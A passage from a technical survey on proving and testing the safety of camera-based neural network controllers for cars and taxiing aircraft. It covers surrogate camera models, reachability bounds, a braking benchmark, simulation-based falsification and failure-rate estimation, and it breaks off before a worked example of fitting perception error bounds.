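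To split a loose cell, Geng and colleagues simulate a run from the centre of each half that a possible cut would create, then choose the cut that makes the controller's actions differ most. When the task was balancing a pole on a moving cart, which has four state variables, this left 8.2% of the starting set unresolved after 800 seconds, compared with 21.9% when they halved every variable. In a braking task, also with four variables, more than half remained unresolved. A poor cut wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the simulations only guide the cuts and every verdict comes from the computed bounds.

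Backward analysis starts from the unsafe states and computes which earlier states could lead to them. The procedure runs forward analysis for part of the drive, then uses backward analysis to show that no state in the current box can reach the obstacle in the time left. Suppose every state in the box has the car at least 6 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 5 m/s. Even with the brake released, the car in this benchmark stops within 5.1 m. No later estimate could cause a collision, so the analysis can skip the remaining images.

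### Why the bounds loosen

Each step of forward analysis starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so small errors accumulate. For example, suppose the taxiing aircraft has perfect perception, is on the centreline and has a heading error between −10° and 10°. If we ignore sideways movement, the controller sets a steering angle of −0.44 times the heading error and holds it for one second. In that second the aircraft travels the distance between its front and back wheels, so its heading changes by about the steering angle, and an error of 10° shrinks to about 5.6°.

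An analysis that stores heading and steering as two separate intervals, [−10°, 10°] and [−4.4°, 4.4°], has to allow for an aircraft that points 10° to the right and steers further right, which this controller would never do. Its bound grows to 14.4° after one second and to about 30° after three, when the true error is below 2°.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* calls this one-step error. Cai, Fan and Bak reduce it by adding the equations of motion to the joined network as a final layer, so that the bounds preserve the link between each state and its action. This failed at first for the aircraft because the verifier's early bounds on the steering angle extended past 90°, where the tangent in the equations becomes infinite. Cai, Fan and Bak then switched to an exact method that stores each set of outputs with the inputs that produced it. This method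 is feasible only for moderately sized ReLU networks.

Rounding to whole cells also adds error. Suppose a car is 59.4 m to 60 m from the obstacle and rolling at no more than 0.3 m/s with the brake released. In one step of 0.05 seconds, it moves at most 1.5 cm and slows by 0.13 m/s. The reachable set then extends 1.5 cm into the next cell, so that whole cell counts as reachable, and the speed range rounds back up to 0.3 m/s. This happens at every step, so the computed set touches the obstacle after 99 steps, although the car would have stopped within three steps, after moving less than 3 cm.

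Because of this effect, Cai and colleagues could not verify any braking cells when they rounded after every step. They then unrolled the loop, chaining several copies of it into one large network, bounding them together and rounding only at the end. They verified 384 cells when rounding every two steps and 2,669 when rounding every three. Longer chains took too much computation. In the taxiing example, keeping the link between state and action reduced the final reachable set from 661 cells to 383, and two-step unrolling reduced it to 240.

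Cai and colleagues also found that a slower controller can be easier to verify. When they cut the control rate from 20 to 5 updates a second, the number of cells with simulated collisions rose by 4.4%, but the share of unresolved cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%. The car moves further between updates, so rounding adds less relative to the distance moved. A higher verified share therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better controller.

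The networks contribute more to the looseness than the equations of motion do. Geng and colleagues compared computed reachable sets with thousands of simulated runs in four control tasks. They attributed 67% to 78% of the excess width, on average, to the surrogate camera and controller networks, and 96% for the largest starting sets in one task. Better bounding methods reduce the excess but take longer. On their braking task, interval bounds took 0.13 seconds per starting set and left the car's safety margin uncertain by 1.96 m, while the tightest method took 149 seconds and reduced the uncertainty to 0.21 m.

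### Cameras derived from geometry

For a simple scene, an engineer can derive g from optics without any training images. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft landing on a runway, which it reduces to two edge lines. In an ideal pinhole camera, a point x metres to the side and y metres ahead appears at a position proportional to x/y, and a ReLU network cannot compute this division exactly. The paper therefore describes the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines fall in the image, which moves the division out of the camera model and into the equations of motion.

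The camera network then only has to compute which pixels each line crosses. ReLU neurons can do this with weighted sums and sign tests, using 68 neurons per pixel for each line. An image of 16 by 16 pixels therefore needs 17,408 neurons per line. Verification took an average of 76 seconds for each region of the state space, or about 86 hours for a grid of 4,096 regions. Every pixel in these images is either black or white, and the model includes no noise.

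Another geometric method uses the fact that a camera with a limited number of pixels takes exactly the same picture from slightly different positions. Mitra and colleagues describe how P. Habeeb and colleagues divided a vehicle's positions into such image-invariant regions and ran the single image from each region through the loop. There can be as many regions as there are different images the camera can take. The analysis already took about an hour on synthetic road scenes with 800 triangle edges. Later work that stores a range for each pixel handles considerably larger problems.

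In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) extend the approach from lines to flat shapes such as stop signs and runway markings. They derive a network's fixed weights from the camera's focal length and resolution and the target's shape, then use this network to train another that estimates the camera's position and orientation with a proven limit on the error.

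That limit holds if the whole target is in view, poses that produce the same picture lie close together, and the black-and-white image differs from the model's image by no more than a fixed amount of pixel noise. The proof covers the estimate but not the closed loop, so an engineer would still have to show that the vehicle tolerates the error. The proof's advantage is that engineers can test the noise condition on real images. Santa Cruz and colleagues used an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness, to check their estimates of a camera's pose relative to a traffic sign.

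### Cameras learned from images

Most roads contain too much detail for a geometric model, so researchers train g on examples. Katz and colleagues used a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. The generator draws an image for a given state. The other network learns to distinguish drawn images from real ones, and the generator learns to draw images that the other network classifies as real. Their 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and covered 200 m of one runway. The latent variables mainly had to capture the dashes of the centreline, which move in and out of view as the aircraft rolls forward.

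The verifier could not handle a standard image generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network with four hidden layers to imitate one. When they trained the simpler network directly as a GAN, it produced only views between the dashes. Verification with that generator would have missed a large share of the images the aircraft's camera captures.

With the better generator, they proved that an aircraft starting anywhere across the runway's width, with a heading error of up to 10°, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. They also proved that it never leaves the runway for most starting states, but not for those near the edge with the nose pointing outwards. Some aircraft starting there probably do leave the runway, because they have too little room to turn.

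A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, which makes the scope of a proof hard to describe. A range of latent values can't be translated into hours of daylight or millimetres of rain. Katz and colleagues narrowed their range from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced faulty images near the ends, and Cai and colleagues limited theirs to ±0.01 for the braking car.

A wide range of latent variables makes the bounds loose. In December 2025, Geng and colleagues proposed removing these variables and using a deterministic world model that generates one image for each state. On their braking task, this reduced the uncertainty in the safety margin from 1.83 m with a GAN to 0.48 m. The model's images also resembled the simulator's more closely, and the simulated car's path was slightly closer to the true one. But a proof with one image per state doesn't cover changes in lighting or weather,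 and such variation causes many perception errors.

Geng and colleagues also trained their camera model to generate images that make the controller act as it would on the real ones. In a task where a car climbs a hill, this reduced the deviation from the true path from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%. But a model trained this way may fit one controller instead of the camera. This happened when they gave too much weight to matching the actions, and the images got worse while the actions stayed accurate. An engineer who retrains the controller would therefore have to check the camera model again.

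The stochastic world model of Akinwande and colleagues (September 2026) restores the variation but gives it a physical meaning. For colour images of the braking scene, z is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, so a proof over this range covers a stated set of conditions. The state determines the geometry of the image, while z rescales and shifts whole layers of image features. Akinwande and colleagues trained the model on 150 simulated drives in one virtual town and set aside another 40 for validation and 50 for testing. Training takes about 30 seconds.

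During verification, z can take a new value at every step, so the proof also covers unrealistic changes, such as the sun jumping from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. This makes the bounds looser than necessary but does not weaken the guarantee. The guarantee does not cover rain, fog, other vehicles or other roads.

### The braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues introduced the emergency braking benchmark in greyscale and colour versions, both at 32 by 32 pixels. Akinwande and colleagues ran their procedure on the same greyscale GAN and controller, which allows a direct comparison of verification methods.

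| Method and surrogate camera | GPU-hours | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, greyscale GAN | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, greyscale GAN | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour world model | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

*Verdicts on 10,000 cells at 20 control updates a second.*

The newer procedure settled every greyscale cell. The computing times are not strictly comparable because Cai and colleagues did not specify their hardware. The newer procedure needed less than 10 GPU-hours for the 2,669 cells that the older method had verified. Nearly all the remaining time went on cells that the older method had left unresolved.

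Backward analysis verified 3,774 of the greyscale cells, basic forward analysis 2,208, and refinement with tighter bounds another 551. Unrolling, the main advance in the earlier work, verified only three. Akinwande and colleagues have not yet established why it contributed so little.

Many of these verdicts do not depend on the camera. The car slows by 2.53 m/s every second even with the brake released, so by the equations of motion it stops in time in about 3,770 cells, whatever the network outputs. About 3,300 other cells contain states from which even full braking cannot prevent a collision. Perception can therefore change the verdict only in the remaining 2,900 or so of the 10,000 cells.

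The number of cells that are safe without braking is very close to the number that backward analysis verified. They may be largely the same cells, although similar totals do not prove it. Backward analysis settled all 2,669 cells that the older method verified, so if the two sets are largely the same, the older method verified mostly cells in which the car did not need to see the obstacle. The more important result would then be the 2,762 cells that the newer procedure verified by other means, where the car has to brake in time.

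Verification of the colour version is unfinished. Cai and colleagues tested it only at 10 updates a second, where they verified 5,707 cells and left 7.8% unresolved. At the full rate, verification with the colour GAN needed more memory than an H100 data-centre GPU has. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with their world model and resolved over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells.

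The remaining 20% will probably take much longer than the first 80%. On greyscale images, the procedure passed 80% after 160 GPU-hours and needed 880 more to finish. At the same ratio, the colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. That is a lot of computation for one stationary obstacle, two state variables and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each additional variable, such as the speed of a car ahead, multiplies the number of cells.

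### More accurate networks are harder to verify

The colour result also depends on a change to the perception network. The original benchmark's network uses attention, which is difficult to bound, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image. To measure the difference, they spent about 10 GPU-hours on each of three networks, starting each on the same block of cells, with the car 11 to 17 m from the obstacle and moving at 9 to 12 m/s.

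| Perception network | Parameters | Average error | Cells verified | Time per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 | 5 minutes |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 | 11 minutes |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 0.166 m | 10 | 58 minutes |

The two small networks are equally accurate, so comparing them isolates the effect of attention, which roughly doubles the time per cell. The larger network more than halves the error but takes five times as long as the slower small network. It takes longer because the extra parameters that improve its accuracy also give the verifier more to bound, not because of the accuracy itself.

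An engineer may therefore have to choose between a smaller, less accurate network with a proof and a more accurate one supported only by tests. The smaller network can be the better choice when the vehicle has room to spare, because the proof shows that the loop tolerates its errors in every covered state. When the vehicle is close to the limit of its brakes, an extra 20 cm of error could turn a safe cell into an unsafe one. Three networks on one benchmark are too few to show how general this trade-off is, although the image classifiers trained for certified accuracy followed a similar pattern.

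### The gap between the surrogate and the camera

These closed-loop proofs all apply to the surrogate camera. No theorem bounds how often the real camera takes an image that g cannot produce, or how much such images matter. Researchers instead measure how closely the generated images match held-out ones.

Akinwande and colleagues used two measures to compare images. Root mean square error is the typical difference in pixel brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better. Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images.

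| Scene and surrogate | Parameters | Brightness error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing, world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

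The world models did better throughout, with far fewer parameters on the braking scenes. But the comparison on those scenes probably favours them. They were trained on the same set of simulated drives that the test images came from, while the GANs' training images are unpublished. The colour world model was also given the true height of the sun for each test image, whereas the GANs' latent variables were kept at the middle of their range. In the taxiing test, the GAN had the advantage because its training data included the test images.

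The greyscale benchmark, the one with a complete proof, used the surrogate with the lowest structural similarity in the table. The proof is therefore weak evidence about a car, though it is a strong result about verification methods. The colour world model is closer to the simulator, but its typical error of 0.118 is still about 30 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, while robustness proofs for image classifiers usually cover changes of one to eight steps. Katz and colleagues suggest that future work add pixel noise to the generated images, which could cover small errors in them. Covering errors of 30 steps would take far more noise than verifiers can now handle, and the noise would bring back the thousands of varying inputs that the surrogate was meant to remove.

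Average similarity can also hide a missing type of image. To check for this, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find their generator's closest possible match to each of the 10,000 training images. This measure, which they call recall, identified the generator that omitted the centreline dashes. But it only covers the collected images, which all came from one stretch of runway in a simulator. If none of them shows skid marks or wet tarmac, a generator's inability to draw these would not lower its score.

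Safety depends on whether the perception network returns the same estimates for generated images as for real ones. Geng and colleagues come closer to measuring this by comparing the controller's actions and the resulting paths. On their braking task, the path deviated from the reference by 4.45% of the state range with the deterministic model and 5.26% with the GAN, although the deterministic model's computed bounds were much tighter. They leave a statistical limit on this deviation to future work. Geng and colleagues, Katz and colleagues, and Akinwande and colleagues all used reference images from a simulator, so the errors they measured do not include the difference between simulated and real images.

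## Searching for failures in simulation

Falsification only requires running the system in a simulator, which renders the camera images and simulates the vehicle's motion. The network's size hardly matters because falsification doesn't require computing bounds on its outputs. This makes it the easiest way to examine a closed loop, and it scales to the driving software of commercial vehicles.

### From a requirement to a number

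Engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "the distance to the obstacle always stays above 2 m". A yes-or-no verdict gives a search little guidance, because a car that stops 2.1 m from the obstacle passes just like one that stops 20 m away. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses signal temporal logic, which gives each run a margin as well as a verdict. The margin is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. Researchers call this margin robustness, but it is unrelated to the local robustness of a network.

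For an "always" requirement, the margin is the smallest value over the run:

ρ = minₜ (dₜ − 2)

The table shows two runs of the car from the earlier example, which travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². In one run, the car starts braking 15 m from the obstacle. In the other, the perception module detects the obstacle 0.4 seconds late.

| Time | Distance, prompt detection | Distance, late detection |
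|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15.0 m | 15.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 10.6 m | 10.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 7.5 m | 5.9 m |
| 1.5 s | 5.6 m | 3.0 m |
| 2.0 s | 5.0 m | 1.4 m |
| 2.5 s | 5.0 m | 1.0 m |
| **Margin** | **3.0 m** | **−1.0 m** |

In the second run, the car never touches the obstacle but violates the requirement by a metre. For "eventually", the margin is the largest value instead of the smallest. For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two margins, and "not" reverses the sign.

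Engineers can combine these rules. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, required an aircraft to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended. With p as the offset, the margin is:

ρ = maxₛ≤₁₀ minₜ≥ₛ (1.5 − |pₜ|)

For each possible arrival time s, the formula takes the smallest margin from then on, then keeps the largest of these values. An aircraft that stays within 0.9 m from the eighth second onwards therefore has a margin of at least 0.6 m. If a requirement combines a distance with a speed, the engineer has to scale them first, or the rule for "and" will compare metres with metres per second.

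### Driving the margin below zero

One simulation gives the margin for one choice of scenario parameters, such as the time of day and the starting speed. Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem, and any result below zero is a counterexample. There is no formula for the margin, and a run can take a minute, so the search has to make good use of each one. Bayesian optimisation does this in four steps:

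1. Simulate a few scenarios spread across the parameter ranges and record their margins.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the margin of any untried scenario, along with the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. Simulate the scenario most likely to give a low margin, either because the model predicts one or because the prediction is very uncertain.
4. Add the result to the data and repeat from step 2 until the margin is negative or the budget runs out.

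Suppose the car's margin is 3.0 m with the sun at 80°, 2.6 m at 45° and 1.1 m at 15°. The model predicts smaller margins as the sun gets closer to the horizon, so the search tries 5°. Glare delays detection by 0.4 seconds, and the margin is −1.0 m.

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenarios, keeps those with the lowest margins and shifts its sampling towards them. A Halton sequence spreads scenarios more evenly than random draws would, without using any feedback.

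### Scenic and VerifAI

An engineer also has to define which scenarios the search may try. A program in Scenic, a language designed for this purpose, describes a family of scenes. The engineer gives some features fixed values and others ranges or probabilities, and can add constraints that every sampled scene must satisfy. In *Scenic* (2020), a program of about 20 lines generates many variations of bumper-to-bumper traffic.

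VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, searches these scenes (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019, *VERIFAI*). The engineer supplies a runnable model of the vehicle with its perception and control code, a description of the environment and a requirement. VerifAI picks parameter values, sends them to the simulator, computes the margin of the resulting run and uses it to choose the next values. It returns the counterexamples and a table of the parameters that produced them.

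The parameters describe objects and conditions instead of pixels, so people can interpret the failures. In one test, a car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle, and it used a network to estimate the distance to the cones. The search could vary the positions of objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

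Fremont and colleagues applied the same tools to TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system. The Boeing team did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the testers could not aim at known gaps. Their Scenic program sampled six parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |
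| Starting offset | Up to 8 m either side of the centreline |
| Starting point along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Starting heading | Up to 30° off the runway's direction |

The system did so badly that random sampling was enough to find failures. In over 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, the aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Plotting the margin against each parameter revealed several causes. The system performed poorly in the early morning, and the aircraft veered off the runway around 1,450 m, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings.

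Performance also fluctuated on clear afternoons, although the images were bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. They repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the fluctuations disappeared. They then replaced the network's estimates with the ground truth and reran the counterexamples. Every run met the requirement, so the network, not the controller, had caused all of these failures. Any engineer with a simulator can run this replacement test with little effort.

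The same program can also produce new training images.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| New scenes, with more from the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network handled the crossing better but did worse on the rest of the runway. Adding failures to an existing training set was less successful. When Fremont and colleagues added 20% more images from the crossing, the network met the requirement in 73% of runs, compared with 85% when they added ordinary scenes instead. Counterexamples may not be good training data for fixing the faults they identify. Engineers can also use them to build a model of the perception module's errors.

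Researchers have since extended these tools. *ScenicRules* (2026) uses Scenic for a driving benchmark with several simultaneous requirements and notes that Scenic works with the CARLA and MetaDrive simulators. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to turn crash reports into scenarios, then generates 2,000 random variants of each that preserve the geometry of the crash. This saves engineers from inventing every scenario, but it draws only on past crashes. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) takes Scenic scenarios from simulation to a test track.

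### Testing the network only where errors matter

Many perception errors are harmless, so a search that looks for any error wastes most of its runs. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia avoid this with compositional falsification, which analyses the vehicle and the network separately:

1. Replace the network with one that is always right, and find the starting states from which the vehicle stays safe.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and find the starting states from which the vehicle still stays safe.
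3. Take the states that are safe in step 1 but not in step 2. This is the region of uncertainty, where perception decides the outcome.
4. Search for images from this region that the real network gets wrong.
5. Run the complete system on those images and check whether the errors cause a violation.

Steps 1 and 2 are fast because they need no images. In the braking benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues analysed, the region of uncertainty would be the roughly 2,900 of 10,000 cells in which perception can change the verdict.

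Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away. Radar measured distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, the car relied on a network that classified camera images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. To search these images, they described each one by three numbers: the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested networks on 1,000 combinations of these numbers and interpolated between the results to find where errors were likely.

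One of the networks, AlexNet, tended to fail to detect vehicles in the middle of the road. The table gives the margins for two starting states in which this happened.

| Starting speed and distance | Vehicle's position in the image | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 31 mph, 56 m | Middle | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Left | 12.41 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Middle | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Right | 9.09 |

The requirement was a distance above zero, so a margin of −24 means that the simulated car continued 24 m through the obstacle. Other errors were harmless. For example, when the car started at 28 mph and 50 m from the obstacle, it stopped with a margin of 9.93. The other network, Inception-v3, made an isolated error on a vehicle 4.88 m away, but at that distance the car used radar instead of the camera.

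Dreossi and colleagues used a desktop computer to test AlexNet, which has about 60 million parameters, and Inception-v3, which has about 24 million. The largest perception network in the closed-loop proofs on the braking benchmark had 1.73 million. Dreossi and colleagues also tested a smaller cow-detection network, whose layer sizes imply about 2.1 million parameters. It was 95% accurate on validation images, but most of the misclassified road images they found led to a collision.

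However, the region of uncertainty can be too small, because a vehicle may drive safely when its perception is always right or always wrong, yet crash when it alternates between the two. The Tempe car discarded an object's history each time it reclassified the object, so alternating labels may have been worse than a constant wrong one. For such a controller, an engineer would also have to simulate intermittent errors in step 2. For a distance estimator, the engineer would also have to choose how large the error can be, because "always wrong" doesn't specify this.

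### Searching for likely failures

A falsifier may return a failure that requires a very unlikely coincidence. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely failure. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. The method trains a second program, the adversary, by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). At each step, the adversary adds a disturbance a, such as an error in a measured position, and receives a reward of log p(a), which is higher for more probable disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, the adversary receives a large penalty. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary earns the highest total reward by finding the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure.

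In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) used the method on perception software for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They added simulated rain to 123 recorded driving scenes. A failure was a lost vehicle, a position error above 2 m or a badly wrong prediction of where a vehicle would go. In heavy rain, the failure rate was 51.2% with the search and 25.1% with random rain. In a separate example, removing 15 laser points from the front of a vehicle turned its estimated heading by almost 180°. Because the scenes were recordings, a wrong estimate could not change the car's path or cause a collision.

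The strongest recent result comes from *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), which tested a commercial self-driving truck's planning software in closed loop while another vehicle cut into its lane. It added random errors to the other vehicle's perceived position, with a lengthwise standard deviation of 2 m at a distance of 50 m. The paper compared random errors with two search methods, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. The second method repeatedly trains a generator on the most dangerous error sequences found so far. Each search method had 1,000 training runs before the test.

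| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

A simple academic driver model crashed in 40.1% of runs with random errors, so finding failures in such models is weak evidence that a search method will be useful for commercial software. Adaptive stress testing kept producing variations of a few similar failures. The diffusion method produced fewer collisions, but they were more varied, and the errors needed to cause them were much more probable. Of its nine collisions, four were physically unavoidable by the end and five were failures of the planner.

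The search methods chose errors in order to cause crashes, so these percentages are not crash rates. Warner and colleagues also added errors to the true position instead of running a perception network on images. Their noise model treats the error at each moment as independent, so it assigns an extremely low probability to a long run of similar errors, which a single patch of glare could cause on a real camera. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also corrupts the perceived state directly, using a language model to choose the errors. It runs each scenario with and without the errors to separate failures caused by perception errors from those that would have happened anyway.

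### Estimating how often failures happen

To estimate a failure rate, the engineer needs a probability distribution over scenarios, which describes, for example, how often each traffic pattern occurs. Random sampling from this distribution works but is slow for rare events. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes about ten million runs.

Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often and corrects for it afterwards. If p(x) is the natural probability of scenario x and q(x) the probability with which the engineer samples it, each failure counts with weight p(x)/q(x):

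P(failure) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail

For example, suppose very low sun occurs in 1 of 1,000 drives, and an engineer simulates 1,000 drives, half of them with very low sun. Each failure in low sun has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of the low-sun drives fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used this method to test a network that drives by camera among five other cars on a simulated motorway. The cross-entropy method learned which starting positions, speeds and driving styles were dangerous, and produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling.

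The correction works only if the sampling covers every kind of failure. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that importance sampling can fail otherwise. O'Kelly and colleagues' results may include an example. For a policy without a camera, 1.3 million random runs gave a rate of 133 per 100,000 for one type of near-collision, with a standard error of 3.2. Importance sampling with 100,000 runs gave 108 per 100,000, with a standard error of 9.5. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, and the importance-sampling estimates were also lower at most of the other danger thresholds. Some failures may have been too rare in the learned distribution.

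Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of runs come within 10 m of another car, a tenth of those within 5 m, and so on, five such stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used this method on OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles of simulated motorway driving, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods need. The estimated failure rate depends on how well their traffic model, learned from recordings of human drivers, matches real roads.

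### When a search finds nothing

What a clean result means depends on how the engineer chose the runs. If the runs are independent random draws and the true failure rate is p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate is therefore at most about 0.1%. Warner and colleagues' 2,000 clean runs imply that the truck's collision rate is at most about 0.15% per cut-in under their noise model, and the collisions they found by searching do not contradict this. To lower that bound to one in a million, they would need three million clean runs. At their speed and price, that would take about four and a half years on one machine, or about $47,000 of computing spread over many machines.

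The limit applies only to the distribution the engineer sampled from and the software version tested. If a run fails and the engineer fixes the fault, the count restarts from zero with fresh scenarios.

When an optimiser finds no failure, the result gives no such limit, however many runs it made. Each run depends on the previous ones, and nearly all of them may have been in one small part of the scenario space. With AlexNet, the margin jumped from 12.41 to −24.38 when the other vehicle moved sideways in the image, because the network either detects a vehicle or does not. Bayesian optimisation assumes that similar scenarios have similar margins, so successful runs nearby could lead it to search elsewhere and miss the failure.

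The results also depend on the search settings. When Warner and colleagues changed only the learning rate of adaptive stress testing, the share of runs with a collision fell from 96% to 3%. An engineer who used only the poor setting could have concluded that the truck was much harder to crash. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that falsification usually covers only a limited part of the failure space, and proposes a form of importance sampling with a guaranteed limit on its error after a finite number of runs.

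One sign of a poor search is a narrow scenario space. A taxiing test limited to the first kilometre of the runway would not have reached the crossing at 1,450 m, and a test at noon would not have included the aircraft's shadow.

A poorly chosen requirement can also lead the search to trivial failures. Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m of the centreline, and chose starting positions from which it always could. If they had required it to stay within 1.5 m at all times, every run that began 8 m away would have failed immediately. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car, which made sideswipes score as more dangerous than front or rear collisions, so their search found many sideswipes.

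A budget fixed in advance is also a warning sign when an optimiser chooses the runs, although the 3/n rule requires one for random sampling. Ghosh and colleagues declare success after a fixed number of failed attempts by Bayesian optimisation, but that number alone is little evidence that no counterexample exists. If the lowest margin found was 3 m after 50 runs, 1 m after 100 and 0.2 m after 150, a search that ended there probably stopped just short of a counterexample. The reviewer should ask how the lowest margin changed over the runs, and whether searches from other starting points levelled off at the same value. It also helps to plant a known fault in the perception module, such as blindness to orange vehicles, and check that the search finds it within the same budget.

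## Building a simple perception model from counterexamples

When a simulated run ends in a crash, the simulator has recorded the true state and the perception module's estimate at every step. Ghosh and colleagues use these records to build a surrogate perception model, then design a controller that tolerates the modeled errors, leaving the perception module unchanged. They first posted the method in 2019 and presented it at the American Control Conference in 2021.

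### The case against white-box analysis

Ghosh and colleagues want to find robust controllers without white-box analysis, which they appear to consider "very expensive, at best, and impossible, at worst". Read literally, their sentence applies those words to working without white-box analysis. But their method doesn't use the network's weights, and the reason they give, the lack of a formal specification for perception, is an obstacle to white-box analysis.

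Closed-loop proofs like those on the braking benchmark do take a lot of computation, but not every query about a network does. The missing specification is a harder problem, although a surrogate camera can supply one for simple scenes. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also treats approximating the perception module as the practical approach, because the approximation lets the analysis work with a few state variables instead of images.

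### The loop

A simulator's full state includes everything needed to draw the scene, such as the time of day and the colour of every car. The model uses only a short list of variables s, such as distance and speed. One relation replaces the camera and the network together:

ŝ ∈ h\*(s) ⊕ E(s)

Here h\* is an initial guess, usually that the estimate equals the true value. E(s) is the set of errors that can occur in state s, and ⊕ means adding each of these errors to the guess. At the start, E(s) contains only zero, so the model has perfect perception. The procedure then repeats four steps:

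1. Search for controller parameters that keep the model safe whichever of the allowed estimates occurs. If the search finds none, stop and report failure.
2. Run this controller in the simulator with the real perception module, and use the falsifier VerifAI to search for unsafe runs. If it finds none within a fixed number of attempts, stop and report success.
3. Otherwise, add the unsafe runs to the data, sort the data into clusters and fit a lower and an upper error bound to each cluster.
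4. Return to step 1 with the new E(s).

This is a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which a learner proposes a solution, a verifier looks for a case where it fails, and the learner uses that case in its next proposal. Ghosh and colleagues also use this scheme on a smaller scale inside step 1, where a gradient-based search from random starting points proposes parameters and the program tests them on the model.

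Each new model must allow the real estimate at every step of every recorded run. A thorough search in step 1 therefore cannot return a failed controller again, as long as that controller's recorded run also violates the model's safety requirement.

### Fitting one cluster by hand

Suppose a car approaches some traffic cones, and its counterexamples contain these four invented points:

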